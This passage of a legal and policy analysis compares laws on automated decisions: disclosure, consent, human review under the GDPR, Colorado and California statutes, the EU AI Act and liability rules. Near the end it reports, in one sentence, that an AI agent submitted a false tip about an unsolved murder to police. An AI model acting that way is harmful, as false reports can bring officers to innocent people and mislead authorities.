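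Privacy groups had asked for more than the draft contained. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Consumer Federation of America* (2026), which the children's advocacy group Fairplay also signed, argues that a vague disclosure can be as useless as none. The groups wanted the notice given before use to state what personal information the system assesses, how much weight it gives each item, what data the developer trained it on and how the deployer tests it. They also wanted the affected person's view, rather than the deployer's, to determine what counts as an adverse outcome.

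The Chamber is right that the statute never mentions "principal reasons", but the legislature told the attorney general to clarify what these disclosures contain. Federal rules already require American lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, and don't accept "internal standards or policies" as a reason. It is therefore hard to argue that giving specific reasons is unworkable for ordinary scoring software. The objection has more force for large language models, whose stated reasons may not match what produced the output. Even then, if an employer can't say why it dismissed someone, letting it disclose less wouldn't solve that problem.

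EPIC's list has a different weakness, which is that a job applicant who receives a page about training data and testing procedures may miss the one line about how to object. Some of this information would be more useful to a regulator or journalist than to the applicant.

The sharpest disagreement is about the sources of data. The August draft required deployers to name each data broker, court, school or employer that supplied information about the person. Crenshaw (2026) complains that the revised October draft kept this requirement and also presumed that deployers know where their vendors get their data. The Chamber would let deployers name only categories of sources, such as "public records". It argues that the statute's phrase "types, categories, and sources of personal data" would make no sense if deployers had to name every source, because the word "categories" would then be unnecessary.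 But "categories" more naturally means categories of data, such as criminal history, which are different from the companies that supplied the data.

Naming the source also matters in practice. Catherine Taylor lost housing assistance in Arkansas because of a mistaken background check. The words "public records" would have helped her little, because she needed to know whose file was wrong. Under the Chamber's narrower proposal, a deployer would name only the source that supplied it directly. This is more reasonable, since a small landlord may be unable to trace a data broker's suppliers, and it would at least give people a company to contact.

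Both sides were still dissatisfied in October. EPIC called the proposed rules a positive step but warned that deployers could use some provisions to evade responsibility. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus its early enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations."

### Consent: opting in and opting out

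Colorado's new act doesn't give anyone a right to refuse an automated decision. The state's older privacy act lets consumers opt out of some profiling, but it doesn't count employees as consumers. The new act lifts that exclusion only for correcting data, so a warehouse worker can correct her record but can't opt out of being assessed by software.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and Article 22(2)(c) lifts the restriction if the person gives explicit consent. The consent must be specific, informed and freely given, and silence or a pre-ticked box is not enough. The person can withdraw consent at any time. Someone who consents also keeps the right to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

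Organisations can often avoid asking for consent, because Article 22 also allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract or authorised by a law that includes safeguards. A lender that relies on consent needs a real alternative for applicants who refuse, such as the €30 manual assessment in the earlier example, because consent is hardly free without one.

California gives people an opt-out instead. If a business is already processing a person's data with the technology when they opt out, it has 15 business days to stop. But a business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. It can also refuse opt-outs for software that it uses solely to assess applicants' ability to do a job or course, or solely to allocate work or set pay, if the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

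Under these exceptions, the business often decides whether an individual's refusal has any effect. The exceptions for hiring, work allocation and pay don't cover dismissal, so the warehouse worker would have either an opt-out or an appeal, but her employer could choose which. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, the opt-out looks like a property rule, but the individual loses it whenever the business prefers to offer an appeal. The worker may not lose much by this, since an appeal lets her explain about the scanner after something has gone wrong, while an opt-out requires her to foresee the problem.

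### Why consent is doubtful at work

A worker who opts out of her employer's software has to tell the person who can dismiss her. To protect her, California prohibits retaliation and requires businesses to say so in their notice. But she would have to show that a bad shift or a missed promotion was punishment for opting out, and employers rarely record such a motive.

European regulators doubt that employees can validly consent to their employer's use of their data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, said in its 2020 guidelines on consent that employees are unlikely to be able to refuse without fearing the consequences. It therefore considers consent an unsuitable basis for most processing of staff data. In 2019 the Greek authority fined a PwC company €150,000 in a case where the company had asked employees to consent to data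 processing that it actually based on other legal grounds. This gave the employees the false impression that they had a choice.

The Board allows exceptions where refusing has no adverse consequences for the employee. In its example, a film crew wants to record in part of an office, and employees who don't want to appear get equivalent desks elsewhere in the building for the day. Under German law, it similarly matters whether the employee gains a legal or economic advantage, or whether both sides want the same thing. For example, an employee could freely agree to let software arrange her shifts around her childcare if a colleague would otherwise do it by hand. It is hard to think of an equivalent for dismissal, because the worker gains nothing by agreeing to let software dismiss her. Even if she signs a consent form, her consent is probably not valid.

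## Legal texts on human final authority

Laws that give a human final authority follow three designs. Some restrict only decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so involving a person works as an *exemption*. Others impose a *review duty*, under which software may produce a result but the organisation must have a person examine it. The strictest create a *reserved decision*, which only a person may make, with software at most assisting.

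Suppose a manager approves the warehouse worker's dismissal after looking at the software's recommendation for five seconds. If the law exempts decisions with human involvement, it helps the worker only if those five seconds don't count as involvement. If the law requires human review, the employer has broken it by not considering her case properly. If the law allows only a person to dismiss workers, she can argue that the software dismissed her and the manager only signed.

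The laws also differ in when the person has to act and in who has to prove what happened.

| Law | Trigger | When the person acts | The person's powers | Proof | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | After the decision, on request | Change the decision | The organisation must show real human involvement | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
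| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The same, defined by a lack of "meaningful human involvement" | After the decision, on request | Change the decision | The organisation must show real human involvement | Up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| California's privacy regulations | A significant decision without human involvement | Before the decision, to stay outside the rules, or on appeal | Make or change the decision | No special rule | Roughly $2,700 per violation, or $8,000 if intentional |
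| Colorado's act | An adverse outcome that software materially influenced | After the decision, on request | Approve, modify or override | The deployer must rebut a presumption that a score had influence | Up to $20,000 per violation |
| California's SB 947 | Discipline or dismissal based primarily on software | Before the employer uses the output | Reject the output | The employer must prove compliance once its use of software is clear | $500 per violation, plus court orders |
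| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Any use of a high-risk system | While the system is running | Disregard, override or stop | The developer must document its oversight measures | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Restricting, suspending or closing a worker's account | At the decision | Take the decision | National law | Up to the GDPR maximum for data protection breaches |
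| California's SB 1120 | Denying, delaying or changing care as medically unnecessary | At the decision | Take the decision | No special rule | Regulatory penalties; a wilful violation is a crime |
| Italy's Law 132 of 2025 | A judge's ruling | At the decision | Take the decision | No special rule | None in the article itself |

### Involving a person as an exemption

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. If an employee took a meaningful part in the decision, the article doesn't apply, and the person affected has no right under it to obtain human intervention or contest the result.

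This gives organisations a reason to add a nominal reviewer. The hypothetical lender from the earlier example paid €15 for a loan officer's review. If that buys 20 minutes of work, having an employee click "confirm" after 20 seconds costs €0.25. Over 10,000 applications, the lender spends €2,500 instead of €150,000, and all 400 wrongful refusals remain. If the authorities accept the click as human involvement, applicants also lose their right to a proper human review, which they would have kept if the lender had admitted that the software decides.

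The exemption also sensibly rewards lenders whose staff do examine applications. But outsiders can hardly tell these lenders from those whose staff just sign off on the software's decisions, because both have an employee's name on every file. European data protection authorities tried to address this in guidelines they endorsed in 2018. Under these guidelines, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the software's profiles without influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

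In its December 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice made the exemption harder to use. A lender had refused a loan to a woman in Germany after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a probability and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself a solely automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal.

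The Court wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the lender's final step counted, the applicant would have no claim under Article 22 against the agency, and the lender usually couldn't explain the score. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle that applies even if nobody invokes it, unlike the right in the old directive.

After this ruling, it matters how much weight the score carries, as well as whether a person is involved. But the Court didn't define "strongly". A lender that refuses 99% of low scorers probably meets the test, while one that refuses 70% might not. The ruling also concerned a score from another company. A court could extend the reasoning to the warehouse's own software, since a manager who follows every recommendation adds very little to the decision. The case is weaker there, though, because the employer holds all the information and can't send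 the worker elsewhere for an explanation.

Uber, whose international headquarters are in Amsterdam, closed the accounts of drivers in Britain and Portugal for alleged fraud. Its software had flagged suspicious patterns, which Uber said a specialised team in Kraków then investigated. A lower court accepted this explanation in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber hadn't shown the team's involvement to be much more than symbolic, so Article 22 of the GDPR applied. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply with an order to explain its decisions.

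The drivers' union also supported a case against Ola, another ride-hailing company. The lower court had found that Ola's system deducted money from drivers' earnings without human involvement, and the appeal court treated the company's fraud scores as automated decisions too. Uber did have a human team, but it lost its case because it couldn't prove what the team had contributed. A driver could never have proved that the team contributed nothing.

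The United Kingdom still distinguishes solely automated decisions from others, but it has loosened the rules for them. Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which Parliament added through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, came into force in February 2026. They define a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and anyone applying this test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Organisations may now take such decisions on most of the usual legal grounds for processing data. They must tell the person about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

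This weakens the motive for using a sham reviewer. A British lender can now lawfully automate its refusals without one, so its only reason to use one is to avoid the safeguards, which cost much less than reviewing every application. But the applicant loses a protection, because the old law required the lender to justify automation in advance, for instance by obtaining her consent. Now she may have to ask for human intervention after an automated refusal.

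The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, says in its guidance on AI that reviewers should take an active part, weigh the recommendation against all the available data and any additional factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. The government can define meaningful involvement by regulation, so a later minister could tighten or loosen the test without a new act.

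In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a smaller change to Article 22, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The draft replaced the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may take them. After the SCHUFA ruling, that would have made little practical difference. The change to the contract exception was more important. Regulators interpret "necessary" for a contract strictly, so a lender whose staff could assess applications by hand would struggle to rely on the exception. Under the draft, automation could count as necessary even if a person could have taken the same decision.

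In early 2026 the change disappeared from drafts in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate. The proposal is separate from the amending law that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. It can't take effect until the Council and the European Parliament agree on a text, so Article 22 still has its 2016 wording.

California's privacy regulations define human involvement more precisely than the GDPR. Zweifel-Keegan explains that the reviewer has to understand the output and how to use it, analyse it with any other relevant information, and have the power to change the decision based on that analysis. Littler, an employment law firm, tells employers that they can take their tools outside the regulations entirely by meeting this standard, but warns that this may be impractical when software ranks thousands of applicants for a few jobs.

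The warehouse manager, who spent five seconds on the output, would not meet the requirement to analyse it, but only the employer knows how long the manager spent. If the employer wrongly treats itself as exempt, the worker doesn't receive the notice that might have prompted her to ask.

### Colorado: review on request

Colorado's act gives an unusually detailed definition of meaningful human review. The Colorado General Assembly requires a reviewer with the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, who must also meet four conditions:

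- They consider the relevant primary evidence that is available.
- They have training in how to conduct the review.
- They do not "default to the system output".
- They have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

In the warehouse example, the primary evidence would include the scan log and, if available, the scanner's repair record. The developer must give the deployer instructions for meaningful human review where applicable. The ban on defaulting to the output is the hardest condition to check, because a manager who agrees with the software 98 times out of 100 may be deferring to it, or the software may have been right each of those times.

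The act gives the worker this review only after an adverse outcome, if she asks for it, and "to the extent commercially reasonable". The review is therefore an appeal, and the dismissal may already have taken effect. A large employer would find it hard to argue that spending an afternoon of one manager's time on a review is commercially unreasonable, but a lender that refuses thousands of people a month might try.

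The attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026, but they were not yet final in early December. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the main provisions. A deployer has 10 days to confirm a request for review and 45 days to finish the review, and AI "may not assist". Without that ban, an employer could have a second system check the first. The rules also extend the act to loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), so they could cover software that affects people who already have a loan.

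**The presumption of influence.** The act covers only software that materially influences a decision, and an employer could easily claim that its manager ignored the software's output. The rules therefore presume influence if the deployer reviewed the output before or during the decision and it was, for example, a score, ranking or recommendation about the person.

A deployer can rebut the presumption by showing that the person who decided independently analysed substantial information other than the output, had the time reasonably necessary to do so, and had the authority and expertise for it. Evidence that the employer made a decision inconsistent with the output also helps. In the rules' example, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review,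 whereas a manager who simply hires the top name on the ranked list can't.

Colorado's review duty contains an exemption. If an employer shows that a manager made a decision independently of its software's score, the act doesn't cover the software for that decision, and the candidate has no right under the act to a letter or a second look. The exemption is generous, because interviews and work samples are evidence of only part of what the employer needs to prove. They show that the manager could have reached a different result, but not that the score had no effect on how the manager judged the interview.

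The attorney general had considered several versions of this test. The Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) listed four questions for deciding whether an output was trivial, including whether the decision matched it and whether the decision-maker saw the primary evidence or only the output. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, reports that the office proposed two competing standards, which differed mainly in how hard the presumption would be to rebut. Ogletree Deakins, another employment law firm, writes that under one of them an employer could show that the decision-maker had recorded an independent judgment before seeing the output. That is better evidence than an interview record, because the output can't have influenced a judgment recorded before the decision-maker saw it.

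Technology companies wanted a much easier test. The trade association CCIA (2026) asked the state to presume that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the act whenever "a human retains full decision authority", even if that person refers to the output. But a manager who spends five seconds on a dismissal also has full authority. The association has some reason to worry about routine uses, since many managers now consult a chatbot about a personnel file. The act already addresses much of that worry by exempting tools that only summarise or organise information for a person. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, also asked for a presumption, but a narrower one closer to the wording of the statute.

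Staney points out that employers bought ranking software so that recruiters could get through applications faster, but the rules now treat a lack of time as a sign that the software made the decision. A court order in a lawsuit by Elon Musk's AI company xAI has suspended enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules on the company's challenge to the rules.

### California: corroborating a dismissal

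California's legislature wanted a person involved before a worker was dismissed, not just on appeal. Its first attempt, SB 7, passed in September 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports that he objected to the bill's "unfocused notification" requirements. In his veto message, he also criticised the bill's overly broad restrictions on how employers could use automated decision tools. The legislature's record for *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025) shows that the veto stood in March 2026.

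By then Senator Jerry McNerney had introduced a revised bill, SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026) describes the act as the first such law in the United States.

Under the signed text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on software to discipline or dismiss a worker. If it relies primarily on software, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If the human can't do so, or finds the software's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use that output. If the software plays a smaller part, the employer doesn't need to have the decision corroborated.

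Whether the review helps the warehouse worker depends on what counts as corroboration. The reviewer may consult personnel files, colleagues' reviews or witness interviews, any of which could reveal the faulty scanner. But the act also accepts the data that the software used. A manager could open the scan log, find the low counts that the faulty scanner produced, and confirm that they match the recommendation, which was based on those same counts.

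An earlier version would have protected her better. The June draft, analysed in the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026), required the reviewer to conduct an independent investigation and compile supporting information. It also covered independent contractors, such as app-based drivers, and let workers sue for damages. The legislature later removed the right to sue and replaced "worker" with "employee", as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show.

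**Proof and penalties.** The act makes violations easier to prove. Once it is clear that an employer used software for a decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. The worker therefore doesn't have to prove how long the manager looked at her file, which she can't know. The clause appears to contain a drafting error. It begins with a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", although the legislature removed "deactivation" from the bill's other provisions and kept "termination". An employer might argue that this burden of proof doesn't apply to dismissals, but the argument is weak because the same sentence later mentions termination.

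The civil penalty is $500 per violation. Suppose a review takes four hours of a manager's time at $60 an hour, and the state discovers one violation in ten. An employer that skips the review saves $240 and faces an average fine of $50. These assumptions are invented, but the fine alone is a poor deterrent. Court orders are a greater threat, and CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) lists reinstatement among the available remedies. Workers can't sue under the act, so they depend on the labor commissioner or a public prosecutor to take up their case. The Senate's budget committee expected an earlier version of the act to cost the labor department at least millions of dollars a year, whereas Colorado budgeted $46,190.

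An individual worker can't waive the act, but a union can do so in a collective agreement if the agreement itself protects workers from algorithmic management. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, the entitlement is inalienable for the worker and tradable for her union. This makes sense because consent at work is doubtful, and a union can refuse an employer's offer with much less fear than a single employee can.

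Supporters of the bill could point to a case recounted by the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment, in which a system's data error ended a California software developer's contract and removed his access to the office and his workstation. He missed three weeks of work without pay before the employer resolved it. A coalition of business groups replied that the bill wasn't tailored to such cases, would expose even the smallest employers to costly lawsuits, and would discourage tools that can reduce bias. The legislature largely answered the point about lawsuits by removing the workers' right to sue from the bill. The objection about tailoring is less convincing against the signed version, because its review and notice duties apply only when an employer relies primarily on software to discipline or dismiss someone. That version also bans a few other uses outright, such as inferring an employee's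 race or disability.

### Europe: a system that people can oversee

Article 14 of the EU AI Act approaches review differently, because it mainly regulates how developers build high-risk systems. People must be able to oversee these systems effectively while they are running. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret, disregard or override its output, and stop the system. The system must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

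From December 2027, these duties will apply to systems used in employment and credit. They make a proper review possible, but they don't require anyone to look at the warehouse worker's case. An employer might comply by putting a trained supervisor in charge of the system at all its sites, with the power to reverse any recommendation, even if that supervisor never opens the worker's file. To have a person examine her case, she would need another law, such as Article 22 of the GDPR or national employment law.

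The act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising people's faces at a distance. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do great harm.

### Decisions reserved to a person

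When a law requires a person to make a decision, a company can't avoid the law by involving a person in a decision that software makes. The EU's Platform Work Directive requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the account of someone who works through a digital platform, or any other decision that harms the worker as much. Uber would have broken this rule if it had applied when the company closed the drivers' accounts and the Kraków team had only confirmed what the software decided.

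The directive doesn't define how much thought a person must give a decision, so reviewers may still rubber-stamp what the software decides. But it does require platforms to have enough staff to oversee their systems, with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and it bars platforms from dismissing or disciplining them for doing so. That protection matters because an employer that bought the software to save time may see a reviewer who often disagrees with it as slow or difficult. A worker can also ask for a review of the decision, and the platform must reply within two weeks. The directive doesn't cover the warehouse worker, because her employer is not a platform.

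California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits health insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is necessary. This person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. A physician who signs a batch of refusals without opening the records violates the law, even if the refusals are medically correct.

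The law still lets insurers use software, including AI, to gather records and compare a request with clinical guidelines, provided the software also considers the patient's own circumstances and doesn't replace the clinician's decision. It is less clear whether software may approve a request by itself. The prohibition lists only denials, delays and changes, but the next sentence reserves every determination of medical necessity to a clinician. Few patients would complain about an automatic approval, and a strict reading that required a clinician for approvals too would make them wait longer for undisputed care.

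Under Italy's Law 132 of 2025, in force since October 2025, when courts use AI, the judge alone decides how to interpret and apply the law, how to assess facts and evidence, and what order to make. A judge who let an AI system weigh the evidence would therefore break the law, even if the judge signed the judgment. The Ministry of Justice regulates the use of AI for organising court services and for administrative tasks.

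The article contains no penalty, and a party will rarely know what happened in the judge's office. But Italy's constitution requires judges to give reasons for their rulings, and a higher court can examine those reasons on appeal. This gives the party more protection than the warehouse worker has, because the manager signs without giving reasons that anyone could test. The protection is incomplete, since a language model can also write the judge's reasons.

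The 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each target. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The human judgment may therefore consist of deciding where, when and under what conditions to activate the weapon.

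In effect, the directive moves most of the human control to an earlier stage. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for urgent military need, and some defensive systems are exempt. The exemption is practical because a ship's crew may not have time to approve each shot at a group of incoming missiles, but this reason doesn't extend to an attack the military plans days ahead.

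In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" matters because a false warning from a machine could lead a president to order a strike by mistake, even if only humans can launch the missiles.

In December 2024, Congress adopted a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out the president's decisions requires positive human actions. A month earlier, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither statement includes a penalty or a means of verification, and the two governments cannot inspect each other's command systems to check compliance.

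## Legal texts and contracts on compensation

Compensation goes to the affected person, unlike a fine. It can come before the action, as a price both sides agree on, or afterwards, as damages. An agreed price is due even if nothing goes wrong, and the person can usually refuse it. Damages require a loss and, normally, a victim willing to claim them.

### Payment before the action: actors and their replicas

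A *digital replica* is a computer-made copy of a real performer's voice or likeness. SAG-AFTRA, the American screen actors' union, has contracts that require consent and payment before a producer uses one. The basic terms for film and television date from the agreement that ended the union's 2023 strike. A studio that wants to scan an actor must give 48 hours' notice, describe the intended use in reasonably specific terms, and get the actor's consent. It then estimates how many days the actor would have needed to perform the scenes in person and pays the actor for those days. Using a replica therefore doesn't reduce the actor's basic fee, though the studio may still save on sets and travel.

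The contract sets no minimum payment for a replica made from existing footage without the actor's participation, and the two sides bargain over the price. Consent isn't required for some uses that the US Constitution protects as free speech, such as satire.

The 2026 agreement with the studios keeps this approach. Screen Daily reports that members approved the four-year agreement with 91.4% of the vote. The union describes "new provisions strengthening consent and compensation" in a statement quoted in *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers* (Hazelton, 2026). The agreement also covers *synthetic performers*, characters that AI generates without copying anyone in particular. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*, producers state that they don't intend to use one in a human role unless it would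 bring "significant additional value" to the film. This is much weaker than the replica rule, because no particular actor can refuse the use of a synthetic performer or claim payment for it, even though it may take an actor's job.

The 2025 commercials contract has similar terms for advertising. It requires 48 hours' notice before work on creating or using a replica, or less if the producer hires the performer at shorter notice (DLA Piper, 2025). Producers also need consent to train AI on performers' data. According to SAG-AFTRA, its chief negotiator said the deal puts "a price tag on digital replica use". *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* (Smizer and Thomas, 2026) introduces the video game agreement, which also sets standards for replicas. Performers can suspend their consent to new replica material during a strike, since otherwise companies could keep using their replicas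 while they picketed.

States have copied the consent terms into law but haven't set a price for replicas. Under California's AB 2602, in force since January 2025, a contract term that lets a digital replica replace work the person would have done in person is unenforceable if it doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union representing them. New York has a similar law. Under another California law, AB 1836, anyone who uses a digital replica of a dead performer in a film or recording without permission owes the heirs at least $10,000.

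The actors' model would be hard to apply to warehouse workers. Pay for a replica can be based on the fee for the same work in person, but there is no going rate for being assessed by software. Actors also bargain through a union, while a worker who needs her wages for next month's rent might accept almost any sum.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Damages can be awarded after harm occurs without the parties having agreed on an amount beforehand. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 rules. The directive counts software as a product, and DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* notes that the directive's preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

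Under the directive, the victim doesn't have to show that the developer was careless. This is close to *strict liability*, under which whoever is responsible for a harm pays for it regardless of negligence or intention. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places must compensate anyone the tiger hurts, whatever precautions the owner took. The directive is milder because the victim must still show that the product was defective, meaning it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

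Any natural person can claim compensation under the directive, including a bystander who never bought the product, but a company can't. The directive covers death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work; and the loss of data that the owner doesn't use for work. It also covers the financial losses that result from such damage.

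Most of the decisions discussed so far, such as refusing a loan, cause financial loss or discrimination, and the directive covers neither on its own. If a robot with faulty software drives into the warehouse worker and breaks her leg, she can claim for the injury and for the wages she loses while it heals, but she can't claim her wages under the directive if faulty software gets her dismissed, because losing a job is a purely financial loss. The baker can't claim the missing €4,800 for the same reason.

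The developer and the maker of any defective component are liable. If the developer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim against the importer or the developer's authorised representative. A deployer is usually liable only if it built or substantially modified the system. No contract, including the terms of use, can limit the victim's rights. According to *EU Product Liability Directive 101*, the new rules remove the €500 minimum and the ceiling on liability.

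**When a court presumes a defect.** Normally the victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. For software this could be hopeless, since the evidence sits on the developer's computers. If the claim is plausible, a court must therefore order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume a defect if:

- the developer fails to disclose that evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm; or
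- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use.

The court must also presume a defect, the causal link, or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that they are likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. A robot that turns into an occupied aisle looks like an obvious malfunction, so the worker probably wouldn't need an expert to examine its neural network.

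In most cases, developers escape liability if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under their control. This defence is important for AI because nobody can fully predict how large models behave, so their developers may well use it. Member states may remove the defence for specific kinds of product.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive and the GDPR

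In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to address some harms that product liability leaves out. It would have applied to fault-based claims, including those against deployers. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases would have presumed that a company's fault caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission gave the example of a job applicant who suffers discrimination in a recruitment process that uses AI.

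In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement on it. Governments and industry had questioned whether the EU needed another liability law on top of the AI Act and the new product rules, and the Commission was by then promising businesses less regulation. Axel Voss, who was steering the proposal through the European Parliament, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for liability rules after incidents involving AI agents, and includes an interview with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left.

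The GDPR fills some of them. Article 82 lets anyone who suffers damage from a breach of the regulation claim compensation, for distress as well as lost money. The company must pay unless it proves it was in no way responsible. The warehouse worker could argue that her scan counts were inaccurate personal data, or that her employer broke Article 22 by letting software dismiss her. Either breach could support a claim for her lost wages, though she would have to show the breach caused her dismissal.

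A breach alone doesn't entitle someone to compensation. A man sought €1,000 from the Austrian postal service after an algorithm it used to guess people's political leanings linked him to a party he disliked. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that he had to show actual damage, although the damage didn't need to reach any threshold of seriousness. The Court has also held that these damages may be awarded only to compensate, not to punish. Awards can be so small that few people will hire a lawyer to seek them. In a 2024 case about leaked Facebook data, Germany's highest civil court suggested that €100 might be appropriate for the mere loss of control over one's data.

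### The draft SAFE AI Act

The United States has no federal law of this kind. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, but that experts say existing law may not cover agents that act on their own.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House of Representatives, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this an ambitious liability regime, but notes that most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), emphasises civil penalties and emergency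 powers instead.

The other conditions protect third parties least. One of Anthropic's AI agents submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, who marked it as spam. If such a tip brought officers to an innocent person's door, that person would have had no notice from the developer and no chance to refuse. Liability is about the only one of the four conditions that could help. The clause offers less to the baker, because he is a customer and may have accepted terms that limit what the developer owes him. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, another proposal, would restrict such terms and make both developers and deployers liable.

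Another proposal in Congress, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The RISE Act of 2025 would instead protect developers from some lawsuits if they published information about how they train and specify their models (VentureBeat, *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*).

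### What a firm expects to pay

A firm that may have to pay damages will compare the cost of preventing harm with what it expects to pay:

**expected payment per action = chance of harm × award × chance that the victim claims and wins**

Suppose a company runs payment agents for small businesses such as the bakery. In this invented example, one payment in 1,000 goes to a fraudster and the average loss is €2,000, so the expected loss is €2 per payment. Only 20% of victims claim compensation and 25% of those win, so 5% of victims receive it. The company therefore expects to pay €0.10 in compensation for each payment its agents make (0.001 × €2,000 × 0.05).

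The company could check every new account number for €0.40 per payment, which would stop 80% of the fraud. The check would prevent €1.60 of losses per payment, so it is worthwhile overall, but the company won't buy it because its own savings would be only €0.08.

| Rule | Award | Claim and win | Expected payment | Saving from the check | Does the company buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damages | €2,000 | 5% | €0.10 | €0.08 | No |
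| Fixed award | €5,000 | 5% | €0.25 | €0.20 | No |
| Reversed burden of proof, so 75% of claimants win | €2,000 | 15% | €0.30 | €0.24 | No |
| Fixed award and reversed burden | €5,000 | 15% | €0.75 | €0.60 | Yes |

The table assumes that the share of victims who claim stays at 20%. More would probably claim, because the expected value of a claim before legal costs would rise from €500 (a 25% chance of €2,000) to €3,750 (a 75% chance of €5,000). If more did, either reform might be enough by itself.

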